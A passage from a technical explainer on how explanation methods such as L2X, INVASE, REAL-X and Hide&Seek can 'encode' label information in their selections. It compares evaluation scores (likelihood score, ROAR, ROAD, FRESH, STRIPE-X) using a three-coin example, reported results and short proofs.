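For "switching", when $a = 1$, there is an even chance that the rule selected $a$. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.5 if it didn't. "Complete" fails the first condition because its selection depends on $c$, which it shows. Anyone who sees that $a$ and $c$ are both 1 knows that the rule selected them. "Always a" also fails the first condition because its selection never changes.

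An explanation can also meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, a fourth coin that affects nothing else could decide whether the explanation shows $a$ or $b$. Nobody could predict the selection from the value shown, but the selection would carry no information about the label, so the explanation would not be encoding.

If an explanation is not encoding, the label's probability given the whole explanation equals its probability given the selected values. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property. Encoding breaks the equality, but it need not make the label easier to predict. For example, the reversed version of "switching", which shows the coin that the label does not depend on, is also encoding. When it shows that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.5, although the probability given the value alone is 0.7.

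Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, arrived at almost the same condition, which they call label leakage. They illustrate it with two independent fair bits whose sum is the label. The rule shows the first bit if both are 1, the second bit if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. Each possible explanation corresponds to a single input, so a reader who knows the rule can recover both bits and their sum. The rule shows only three quarters of a bit on average, although a reader must know both bits to work out the sum every time.

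Oosterhuis and colleagues add a second requirement, that the selection reveal nothing about the hidden inputs. They prove that an explanation meets both requirements exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. This is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition. The rule that follows an irrelevant fourth coin passes the test for encoding but fails here, because the selection reveals how that coin landed. Such a leak is harmless to a reader who only wants to predict the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues object to it because a selection is meant to exclude the inputs it hides, and because hidden inputs usually correlate with the label.

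### Three ways to encode

Puli and colleagues describe three kinds of encoding and check each against their definition.

In position-based encoding, the selected values can be useless for predicting the label. For example, a rule for telling bacterial pneumonia from a common cold could read the patient's full record, then show the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither fact has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which of the two appears. The single pixels that L2X picks are another example.

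Prediction-based encoding is harder to spot because the selected value does look relevant. Suppose a film review also describes the writer's day, calling the day "terrible" and the film "not great". The review is negative because of what it says about the film. But "terrible" is stronger evidence of a negative review on its own, so a rule that predicts the label from the full text and then selects the single word that best supports its prediction shows "terrible". If the writer had liked the film, the same rule would have selected a word that suggests a positive review. Showing "terrible" therefore reveals the rule's prediction from the full text, in addition to what the word itself suggests.

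Marginal encoding hides the control-flow input, as "switching" does. Puli and colleagues built an image version with a coloured area on the left and two photographs of animals on the right, one above the other. The colour determines which photograph the label "cat" or "dog" refers to. The encoding explanation shows that photograph and leaves out the colour. Unlike the patient's height, the photograph is evidence for the label, but part of its apparent predictive power comes from the colour, which the reader can't see.

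An explanation can encode even without a selector and a predictor that train together. Some researchers explain a network by its attention weights, which govern how strongly it draws on each part of the input. Puli and colleagues constructed data and a network in which a third input, never shown in the explanation, determines which of two other inputs gets the most attention. The explanation still encodes even when the network's predictions are arbitrarily close to the best possible.

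### What a hidden deciding input costs the reader

To see the effect on a reader, remove the noise from the coin example, so that the label equals $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Puli and colleagues list every case for this version. Two of them differ only in $c$:

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Label | "Switching" shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $b = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $a = 0$ |

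The label and the coin shown both change between the two rows, but $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so a reader who compares the two explanations can find no reason for the change. A reader who sees only one explanation may wrongly conclude that the inputs left out don't matter. In the chest-pain example, a doctor would see a heart scan for one patient and a chest X-ray for another, but would never learn that troponin determines which test applies.

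In the noisy version, a reader who takes the coin that "switching" shows at face value will also have too little confidence in their prediction. A reader who knew the rule could correct for this, but if the rule is a trained neural network, they would first have to work out its code.

### REAL-X: training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent a code from forming. Like INVASE, it has a selector and a predictor, but the predictor trains only on random masks, by the same procedure as the evaluator model. The selector trains to raise the log-probability that this predictor gives to the label, minus a penalty for each input shown. Because the selector's choices never enter the predictor's training, the predictor cannot learn what they mean. Whether the two networks trained side by side or the predictor finished first made little difference on three synthetic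 datasets, where the evaluator model's AUROC for the two versions differed by at most 0.004.

In the coin example, the predictor now gives a probability of only 0.7 to the value of a coin shown alone, so the objective is $-0.441 - \lambda$ for "switching" and $-0.325 - 2\lambda$ for "complete". Showing $c$ improves the objective when the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.116 nats. Above that, "switching" scores higher again. Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X does encode when it may show only one input.

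Jethani and colleagues first tested REAL-X on the synthetic datasets described earlier, where the sign of the eleventh input determines which of the other ten affect the label. They trained each method on 10,000 examples and tested it on another 10,000, choosing the settings that gave its own predictor the highest accuracy. Since they knew which inputs mattered, they could count what each method found. The ranges cover the three datasets:

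| Method | Cases where it shows the control-flow input | Share of relevant inputs shown | Share of shown inputs that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.5–98.4% | 2.6–10.7% |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 78.5–81.1% | 19.0–22.0% |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 80.4–86.3% | 1.1–3.1% |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 75.6–84.7% | 1.1–1.6% |

The comparison with BASE-X, the control, suggests that the improvement comes from separating the networks. The drawback is that REAL-X shows more irrelevant inputs than INVASE and BASE-X do.

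The accuracy of a method's own predictor does not reveal the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.803 and REAL-X's reached 0.782, but REAL-X scored higher with the evaluator model, as reported earlier.

Lemma 2 predicts that joint training should never show the control-flow input, yet the jointly trained methods showed it in a quarter to three fifths of cases. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit $k$ large enough that showing the input carried no penalty. The café code suggests another reason, because it hides the deciding input under only one of its two conditions. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times per dataset and found that REAL-X identified the control-flow input at a median rate of 100%, compared with about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. They also calculated that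 if INVASE had always shown this input, the share of relevant inputs it showed would have risen from 83–90% to at least 99.8%, so almost every relevant input it missed was the control-flow input.

For the digits, Jethani and colleagues held accuracy roughly constant, as described earlier, which is how L2X ended up with a single pixel.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator model |
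|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The selected pixels help explain the losses. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by showing few pixels or none, which is the code that needs the fewest pixels. INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit, and Jethani and colleagues suspect that it trains poorly with so many inputs. REAL-X picked out the strokes of the digit or the regions that separate one digit from another.

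This comparison favours REAL-X because its selector trains against a predictor built the same way as the evaluator model. Even so, REAL-X loses seven points when the evaluator model replaces that predictor, probably because the selector has adapted to the predictor's particular errors. The known answers in the synthetic data are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on any evaluator.

In the last experiment, Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart, and had each method select blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. L2X's own predictor was right for 75.0% of the test images, but the evaluator model was right for only 54.0% from the same blocks, and guessing would give about 50%. For 50 X-rays, two radiologists then ranked the selections of all four methods, shown in random order, by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis.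 Ties were allowed. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

There were only two raters, but the gap is wide, and the task suits this kind of check because radiologists know which parts of the image should matter. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from its outline and its width relative to the chest. REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart.

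### Other ways to block the code

REAL-X needs a predictor that forecasts well from any subset of inputs, which is difficult because the number of subsets doubles with each input. Ellinson and colleagues tested REAL-X on strongly correlated inputs, using the records of 30,000 credit-card holders and artificial labels, with age as the control-flow input. Across the three datasets of this kind, REAL-X found between 48% and 79% of the relevant inputs, no better than INVASE, which found between 58% and 80%.

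Their own method, Hide&Seek, found 87% to 96%. It trains the selector and predictor together but replaces hidden values with random draws from the data instead of zeros, without indicating to the predictor which values are real. In the coin example, a predictor given "switching" explanations would get three plausible coin values. It could forecast 0.9 when the first two agree but only 0.5 when they differ, for an average log-likelihood of −0.509. "Complete" shows the real $c$ every time and still reaches −0.325, so hiding the control-flow input now lowers the score.

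Leakage is possible even in an ideal version of Ellinson and colleagues' method, which shows or hides each input completely and draws hidden values to fit the visible ones, although they say it is impossible. Suppose the label is one fair coin, which the rule always hides, and there is a second, unrelated coin. If the rule shows the second coin only when it matches the label, and a fresh toss replaces it otherwise, the predictor sees a value that matches the label 75% of the time. Random replacement makes such codes weaker and less efficient, which may be enough in practice. In the tests with artificially correlated inputs, Hide&Seek still identified the control-flow input more than 99.4% of the time.

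Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method and prove that it can't leak. It starts with every input hidden. At each step it either stops or shows another input, based only on the values already visible, and shown inputs stay visible. Because no choice depends on a hidden value, the selection can't reveal one. On the first synthetic dataset with a control-flow input, the method showed that input every time, and its predictor reached an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.792 for INVASE.

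The guarantee limits what short explanations can do, because the method must choose the first input before seeing any values. If it can show two coins, it can open $c$ and then whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label follows, which is "complete". If it can show only one, its choice can't depend on the toss, so it can't produce "switching", and the best likelihood score it can get is the −0.611 of "always a".

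## How does the score differ from retraining a model on the explanations?

An ordinary classifier learns from complete inputs, so it can behave erratically when half the values are missing. The evaluator model avoids this because it trains on randomly masked inputs. Older scores come either from the original classifier or from a new model trained on inputs that the explanation method itself has masked. The second kind is called a retrained score, and one form of it differs from the likelihood score by an amount we can write down exactly.

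### Scoring with the original classifier

*ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, with datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. It includes two scores that need no new model. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicts from the whole text $x$. Write $x_v$ for the selected words alone and $x_{-v}$ for the text without them. Then, with $f$ always referring to that same label,

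$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_v), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-v}).$$

A good explanation has a sufficiency near zero, because the model makes almost the same prediction from the selected words as from the whole text. It also has high comprehensiveness, because removing those words sharply lowers the predicted probability.

Both scores depend on how the classifier treats incomplete inputs. In the coin example, suppose the classifier is a perfect model of the full process and hidden coins are replaced with zeros. On the toss $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, the model gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9. Hiding $a$ changes the input to $(0, 0, 1)$ and lowers the probability to 0.1, so the comprehensiveness of "switching" is 0.8. On the toss $a = 0$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, the label also follows $a$, but hiding $a$ changes nothing because its value was already zero. The comprehensiveness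 is therefore 0, although the explanation selected the right coin both times.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this problem is for images. The experiment used ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68% of the unaltered test images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from showing the first network images unlike any it had seen, rather than from lost information.

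An unfamiliar input can even make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and removed the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the useless inputs had mattered, but when they retrained the model, it held until all 12 useless inputs (75%) were gone.

### Removing inputs and retraining

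Their score, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train four more networks in the same way and average the five accuracies.
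5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues applied this test to 18 methods on three image collections. Together with a second test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, this required 540 altered datasets and, at five networks per dataset, 2,700 trained networks. An evaluator model needs one training run per set of labels. The amount of training ROAR requires has limited how people use it. For example, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

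Three popular, basic methods that use gradients to estimate how strongly the output responds to each pixel did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all. SmoothGrad, which averages the results for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two variants, one that squares the results before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random on all three collections. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why such a small change to the formula matters so much, but they noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels.

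### Keeping inputs and retraining

The second test, keep-and-retrain, replaces everything except the top-ranked pixels, so a better method gives higher accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found that it barely distinguished between methods. This may be because natural images are so redundant that almost any large selection of pixels supports a good prediction, as the 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of them suggests. The likelihood score could have the same problem because it also depends on what an explanation keeps, which is a reason to compare methods on small selections.

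Text researchers use a similar procedure called FRESH. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed it as a way to build a classifier whose explanations are honest about what the classifier read. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on whole texts and use it to give every word an importance score, for instance from its gradients or attention weights.
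2. Cut out the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a separate classifier on these extracts alone, and test it on extracts alone.

The table compares the best version of FRESH with the best version of Lei and colleagues' jointly trained system on each of five datasets. Scores are F1, which measures classification quality and has a maximum of 1.

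| Dataset | Share of text kept | Whole text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The final classifier used only the extract, but the model that chose the extract had access to the whole text, so its choice of words can give the classifier information that the words themselves don't contain. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell why FRESH selected a particular passage.

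One of their checks bears on how much this matters. Annotators read extracts from 100 film reviews, and the majority verdict of three annotators was right for 92% of the unbroken passages, close to the classifier's performance. Nobody had taught the annotators a code, so most of the information was probably in the words. This is only mildly reassuring, because the majority verdict was also right for 84% of random passages of the same length.

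Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a score that deletes the selected words and predicts the label from the rest, which makes it similar to ROAR. The original FRESH instead trains the classifier on the selected words, called the extract. Their proof about FRESH therefore applies to their version, but the original has the same weakness. Under "switching", the extract is a single 0 or 1 that doesn't show which coin it came from. The label equals that value 90% of the time, so a classifier trained on the extracts predicts as well as one that sees all three coins.

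### The gap between the two scores

Suppose we retrain on what an explanation keeps, let the new model see the mask, and measure log-likelihood instead of accuracy. With unlimited data, the model learns the label's probability given the selected values and the fact that the rule selected them. The score is then

$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1)\big], \qquad v = e(x),$$

where $E_v = 1$ means that the rule selected $v$, as before. The likelihood score $L(e)$ uses $q(y \mid x_v)$ in the same place, so

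$$R(e) - L(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1)}{q(y \mid x_v)}\right].$$

Now group the inputs by the explanation they receive. Within a group, the mask and the selected values are the same, and the labels follow the distribution in the numerator. The average of the logarithm within the group is therefore a KL divergence, by definition. Averaging over the groups gives

$$L(e) = R(e) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \parallel q(y \mid x_v)\big)\big].$$

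The likelihood score is the keep-and-retrain score minus the average KL divergence between predictions made with and without knowing why the reader is seeing these inputs. A KL divergence is never negative, so the likelihood score is never higher than the keep-and-retrain score. The two are equal exactly when the explanation is not encoding.

For "switching", the retrained model gives the shown value a probability of 0.9 and the evaluator gives it 0.7. The divergence is 0.116. Subtracting it from −0.325 gives −0.441, the likelihood score from earlier.

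The next table adds two rules from the previous sections. "Reversed" shows the coin that the label doesn't follow, and "c as code" shows $c$ when the three coins favour the label 1 and nothing otherwise. The last column gives the log-likelihood for a model retrained on what each rule leaves out, where a lower figure counts in the explanation's favour.

| Explanation | Keep and retrain | Divergence | Likelihood score | Remove and retrain |
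|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always c" | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.509 |
| "always a" | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 | −0.509 |
| "switching" | −0.325 | 0.116 | −0.441 | −0.693 |
| "complete" | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| "reversed" | −0.693 | 0.087 | −0.780 | −0.325 |
| "c as code" | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 | −0.325 |

Keep-and-retrain gives "complete", "switching" and "c as code" the same maximum score. The likelihood score gives all three different values and scores "c as code" the same as showing nothing. The three tie under keep-and-retrain because $R(e)$ equals the mutual information between the label and the whole explanation, including the mask, minus the constant $H(y)$. L2X and INVASE maximise the same quantity (minus a length penalty for INVASE) when they train their two networks together, so any code that helps joint training also raises the retrained score.

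The identity also suggests a test for encoding: train both models and subtract. With real models, the subtraction is less clean. Write $p$ for the evaluator's forecast, $r$ for the retrained model's forecast and $q_e$ for the true probability given the whole explanation. The measured gap is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_e \parallel p)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_e \parallel r)].$$

If the retrained model fails to learn the code, the second term grows and the gap shrinks, so an encoding explanation can pass the test. A poor evaluator increases the first term, which can make a sound explanation look like an encoding one. A large gap, such as the one between 96.0% and 11.4% for L2X's single pixels, leaves little doubt about encoding, but a small gap could come from errors in either model. The test also needs log-likelihoods, because the gap in accuracy would be zero for "switching".

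### Why removal has the same trouble

ROAR tests the inputs that an explanation leaves behind, but it doesn't expose the hidden control-flow input in the coin example. When $c = 1$, "switching" removes $a$ and leaves $b$ and $c$. The label follows $a$, which is independent of both, so the best forecast is 0.5. When $c = 0$, the rule leaves $a$ and $c$, and the label follows $b$. Knowing $c$ doesn't help, because the label is 1 half the time whether $c$ is 0 or 1. The remaining coins therefore don't help predict the label, and the log-likelihood is −0.693, the lowest that a well-trained model can have.

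Puli and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that ROAR gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. In their simulation, an explanation that shows every input and the five-input version of "switching" both had ROAR log-likelihoods of about −0.69. ROAR has this weakness because $c$ only matters in combination with the coin it points to, so once that coin is removed, leaving $c$ in place doesn't worsen the explanation's score.

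Removal also differs from the likelihood score because it measures how well the label can be predicted from what remains after the selection is removed, while the likelihood score measures how well the selection itself predicts the label. Suppose two inputs are identical copies of the label. An explanation that shows one copy gets the highest possible likelihood score. Under ROAR, it gets the worst possible score, because the other copy is still there and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they remove pixels at several levels partly so that a sudden drop will reveal this.

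Information in the mask raises the keep-and-retrain score, but it worsens the removal score because it helps the new model to predict. In the table, removal gives "c as code" its worst score, as we would want. But the same effect can give a good explanation a bad score. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a dog, it leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise holes. A random ranking leaves no such clue. This may partly explain why gradient methods did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' tests. If so, those results are weaker evidence about the methods than they seem.

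### Filling the gaps

If the shape of the removed region reveals the label, one remedy is to fill the region with plausible content, which researchers call imputation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces a score called ROAD that does this for images. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, then gives the result to the original network. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, because the filled-in image looks much more like an ordinary photograph than one with blank areas does.

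To test whether retraining was still needed, the study ranked eight explanation methods with and without it, using the same imputation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. This is good evidence that imputation can make retraining unnecessary, though both rankings could still be wrong in the same way.

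The coin example contains such an error. If a fresh toss replaces the coin that "switching" removes, nobody can tell which coin is missing. The label still follows the original coin, and a model retrained on the result can do no better than 0.5. Without retraining, the original model follows the fresh toss and is right half the time. "Complete" gets the same result in both cases. Imputation hides the shape of the mask, but the shape doesn't cause the error here.

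Imputation also doesn't remove a preference for blurred explanations. The 2021 study on CIFAR-10 found that two methods with smooth importance maps did slightly better under ROAR than its own method, InputIBA. When the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, its results became similar to those of the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD. The paper analyses the problem using the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Smoothing a map without consulting the network can't add information about the network, so any resulting rise in the score must have another cause. A likely cause is redundancy between neighbouring pixels, since a scattered selection leaves close neighbours of each removed pixel in place, while a smooth one removes them too.

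### Does refilling make leakage impossible?

Imputation helps more with scores that keep the selection. Hide&Seek, described in the previous section, works like keep-and-retrain with the gaps refilled, except that it trains the selector and predictor together. Refilling the gaps makes "switching" score lower than "complete", a difference that plain retraining does not detect.

Ellinson and colleagues give a reason for their claim that an ideal version of the method can't leak. Let $z$ be the input that the predictor receives, with the selected values kept and the others redrawn to fit them. They argue that

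$$p(z) = p(x_v)\,p(x_{-v} \mid x_v) = p(x),$$

so the predictor can't distinguish real values from replacements, and no information can leak. For a selection fixed in advance, this is correct. It fails in two ways when the selection depends on the input.

The first concerns the factor $p(x_v)$. The values shown come only from inputs where the rule selects $v$. These inputs may be unusual, so the refilled inputs may not follow the distribution of the data. For example, if a rule shows a fair coin when it lands on 1 and redraws it otherwise, the predictor receives a 1 three quarters of the time instead of half.

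The second problem is more serious because leakage can occur even if the two distributions match. In the counterexample from the previous section, the rule shows an unrelated coin only when it matches the hidden label. After refilling, the predictor receives two independent fair coins, exactly as in the data, so $p(z) = p(x)$. But the second coin now matches the label 75% of the time, so the predictor's log-likelihood is −0.562, while the likelihood score for this rule is −0.693, no better than a guess. The argument misses this leak because it compares only the inputs, not how they relate to the label.

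In an appendix, Ellinson and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with knockoffs, another way to redraw values. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the inputs that can be swapped with the originals without changing their joint distribution. This holds for a fixed set of inputs but fails when the set depends on the data. The same caution applies to the main argument. In practice, knockoffs didn't help. On the hardest of six synthetic datasets for knockoffs, the method found 89% of the relevant inputs with them and 98% with independent random draws.

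The version that Ellinson and colleagues train is also further from the ideal, because it blends each value with its replacement instead of choosing one or the other. If an input can only be 0 or 1, a blend of 0.8 never occurs in the data, so the predictor can detect the change. Training won't necessarily find such codes, and the experiments in the previous section showed little sign of them. But those experiments covered only particular datasets, and the likelihood score doesn't need to rely on their result.

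### Where retrained scores remain useful

Retrained scores are still in use. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a new gradient method using retraining, leakage-aware tests, tests that alter the input without retraining, and tests of whether the method locates the right object. Retraining seems sensible as one test among several, and it is better than the likelihood score for answering some questions.

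The retrained score and the likelihood score have the same true value when the selected inputs are the same for everyone, as when a hospital chooses five laboratory tests to order for all patients. The selection then carries no information about the individual patient. A model trained only on those five inputs will usually estimate that value more accurately than an evaluator that has to handle every subset.

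Retraining is also appropriate when the extract will be the input to another classifier. Jain and colleagues suggest that people who sort documents could save time by reading only the extracts. If a trained model does the sorting instead, it doesn't matter whether its accuracy comes from the words or from their selection, and $R(e)$ measures how well the system will perform. But a high $R(e)$ doesn't prove that the selected values are informative.

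In ROAR, a drop in accuracy is more trustworthy than no drop. If a well-trained model predicts worse without the selected inputs, those inputs held information that it couldn't recover from the remaining inputs and the mask combined. If accuracy holds up, the selected inputs may be uninformative, the remaining inputs may duplicate their information, or the model may be using the pattern of removed inputs to predict the label.

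Anyone who uses these scores to explain a model also has to choose the labels carefully. Hooker and colleagues retrain on the true classes and acknowledge that the new network is not the one that produced the explanation. In the earlier loan example, the bank's model ignores income, so a correct explanation leaves it out. A network retrained on actual repayments would use income, so that explanation would score lower under ROAR. Retraining on labels drawn from the bank's model reduces this problem, though correlated inputs can still make either ROAR or the likelihood score misleading.

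## Does the score rank misleading explanations below sound ones?

The likelihood score ranks "switching" (−0.441) above "always c" (−0.693), even though "switching" is encoding and "always c" is not. Puli and colleagues define two standards for how a score should treat such cases. A score has weak detection if every explanation that reaches its maximum is non-encoding. It has strong detection if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. Strong detection implies weak detection, because some non-encoding explanation always exists (for instance, one that always shows the same inputs), and every encoding explanation would score below it and so miss the maximum.

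Retrained scores fail the weaker standard because "switching" gets the best possible value under them. The likelihood score meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one.

### Why the best possible score rules out encoding

Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that an explanation with the highest possible likelihood score is not encoding. The proof starts from the condition for reaching the ceiling, which is that the selected values give the same prediction as the whole input, for almost every input. Take all the inputs that receive one particular explanation, with selection $v$ and values $w$. At the ceiling, the full prediction for each of them equals $q(y \mid x_v = w)$. If every member of a group has the same prediction, the group average is that prediction too, so

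$$q(y \mid x_v = w, E_v = 1) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y \mid x) \mid x_v = w, E_v = 1\big] = q(y \mid x_v = w).$$

The left-hand side is the label's probability for someone who also knows that the rule selected $v$. Knowing this does not change the probability, so the explanation is not encoding.

The identity from the previous section extends the result to explanations below the ceiling. Since the keep-and-retrain score can't exceed the ceiling either, the shortfall limits the divergence between the two scores:

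$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \parallel q(y \mid x_v)\big)\big] \leq -H(y \mid x) - L(e).$$

For "switching", the shortfall and the divergence are both 0.116 nats, so the entire shortfall comes from encoding. "Always a" has a shortfall of 0.286 nats and a divergence of zero, so none of it comes from encoding. A score close to the ceiling therefore means there is little encoding, but a score far below it could result from encoding or from something else.

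Theorem 1 depends on the logarithm. Accuracy and AUROC lack even weak detection, because "switching" reaches the maximum on both.

### What goes wrong under a size limit

Weak detection suggests that we can find a sound explanation by searching for the rule with the highest likelihood score. But showing every input also reaches the maximum score, so in practice people search under a size limit. If the limit is one coin, no rule reaches the maximum and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The highest-scoring rule is then "switching", which beats "always a" by 0.170 nats and "always c" by 0.252 nats.

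No non-encoding rule that shows at most one coin can close this gap, even if its choice of coin varies from toss to toss. Under a non-encoding rule, the labels that occur with each explanation follow the distribution predicted from the selected values, so the score is minus the average remaining uncertainty about the label. That uncertainty is 0.611 nats if the explanation shows $a$ or $b$ and 0.693 if it shows $c$ or nothing, so the score is at most −0.611.

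Oosterhuis and colleagues define leakage more strictly and get a more restrictive result. If the explanation must show exactly one input, and every combination of input values can occur, then a rule without leakage can't use any of those values to choose which input to show. They call this a blind selection and describe it as counter-intuitive but apparently unavoidable.

If we raise the limit to two coins, "Complete" becomes available and reaches the ceiling, so the highest-scoring rule in this example is sound again. Whether a search by likelihood score finds a sound explanation thus depends on whether the limit is high enough to include all the control-flow inputs. Someone explaining real data usually doesn't know how many there are.

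### A floor for sound explanations

Non-encoding explanations can score badly, but only down to a point. Without encoding, the likelihood score equals the keep-and-retrain score, which is the mutual information between the label and the explanation, minus $H(y)$. Mutual information is never negative, so

$$L(e) \geq -H(y) \quad \text{for every non-encoding } e.$$

The floor is the score of an explanation that shows nothing. A score below it is therefore evidence of encoding, and we can use this test without knowing how the rule works. In the coin example, "reversed" scores −0.780, which is below the floor of −0.693.

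A score above the floor does not show that an explanation is sound, as "switching" demonstrates. An encoding explanation falls below the floor only when the divergence exceeds all the information the explanation carries about the label. An inaccurate evaluator model can also push a sound explanation below the floor. For example, if the evaluator wrongly gave a probability of 0.9 to the value of a single coin, "always a" would score −0.764.

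### Adding a penalty for encoding

To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the likelihood score. They call the penalty ENCODE-METER and the resulting score STRIPE-X, for "strongly information-penalized evaluator". The penalty is a conditional mutual information,

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,w)}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = w)\big],$$

where the average runs over the explanations $(v, w)$ that the rule produces. For each one, it measures how much we would learn about the label from being told whether the rule selects $v$, if we already knew the selected values. Puli and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. With a weight $\alpha$, the score is

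$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(e) = L(e) - \alpha\,\phi(e).$$

Suppose "switching" shows that $a = 1$. Given only this value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.611 nats. Suppose we also learn whether the rule selected $a$ or $b$ on this toss. Half the time it selected $a$, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9, for an uncertainty of 0.325 nats. The other half of the time it selected $b$, and the probability is 0.5, for an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. The average is 0.509 nats, so learning the selection reduces the uncertainty by 0.102 nats. The same calculation applies to the other explanations that "switching" gives, and the score of "switching" is $-0.441 - 0.102\alpha$.

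"Switching" falls below "always a" once the weight exceeds 1.7, and below "always c" at about 2.5. Puli and colleagues use a weight of 20 throughout their experiments, which gives the following scores in the coin example:

| Explanation | Encoding | Likelihood score | Penalty | STRIPE-X, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complete" | no | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| "always a" | no | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
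| "always c" | no | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| "switching" | yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| "reversed" | yes | −0.780 | 0.102 | −2.82 |
| "c as code" | yes | −0.693 | 0.368 | −8.05 |

The penalty for "switching" is 0.102, slightly smaller than the divergence of 0.116, because it also includes the tosses where $a$ has the same value but the rule selects $b$. The divergence in those tosses is 0.087, and the penalty is the average of the two divergences.

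Theorem 2 states that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, there is a weight above which the non-encoding one scores higher. The likelihood score of an encoding explanation is at most the ceiling, $-H(y \mid x)$, and no non-encoding explanation scores below the floor, $-H(y)$. The ceiling and floor are $I(y; x)$ apart, so an encoding explanation's total falls below the floor when its weighted penalty exceeds $I(y; x)$, which happens at any weight above $I(y; x)/\phi(e)$. For "switching" this formula gives 3.6, but it needs only 2.5 because its likelihood score is already below the ceiling.

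*Demystifying Encoding*, a conference abstract of the same work by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, calls the score DET-X and describes strong detection less strictly, as scoring non-encoding explanations "as high or higher". The likelihood score fails this version too, because it ranks "switching" strictly above two sound explanations.

### How to estimate the penalty

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can reverse the question and measure how much the label reveals about the selection:

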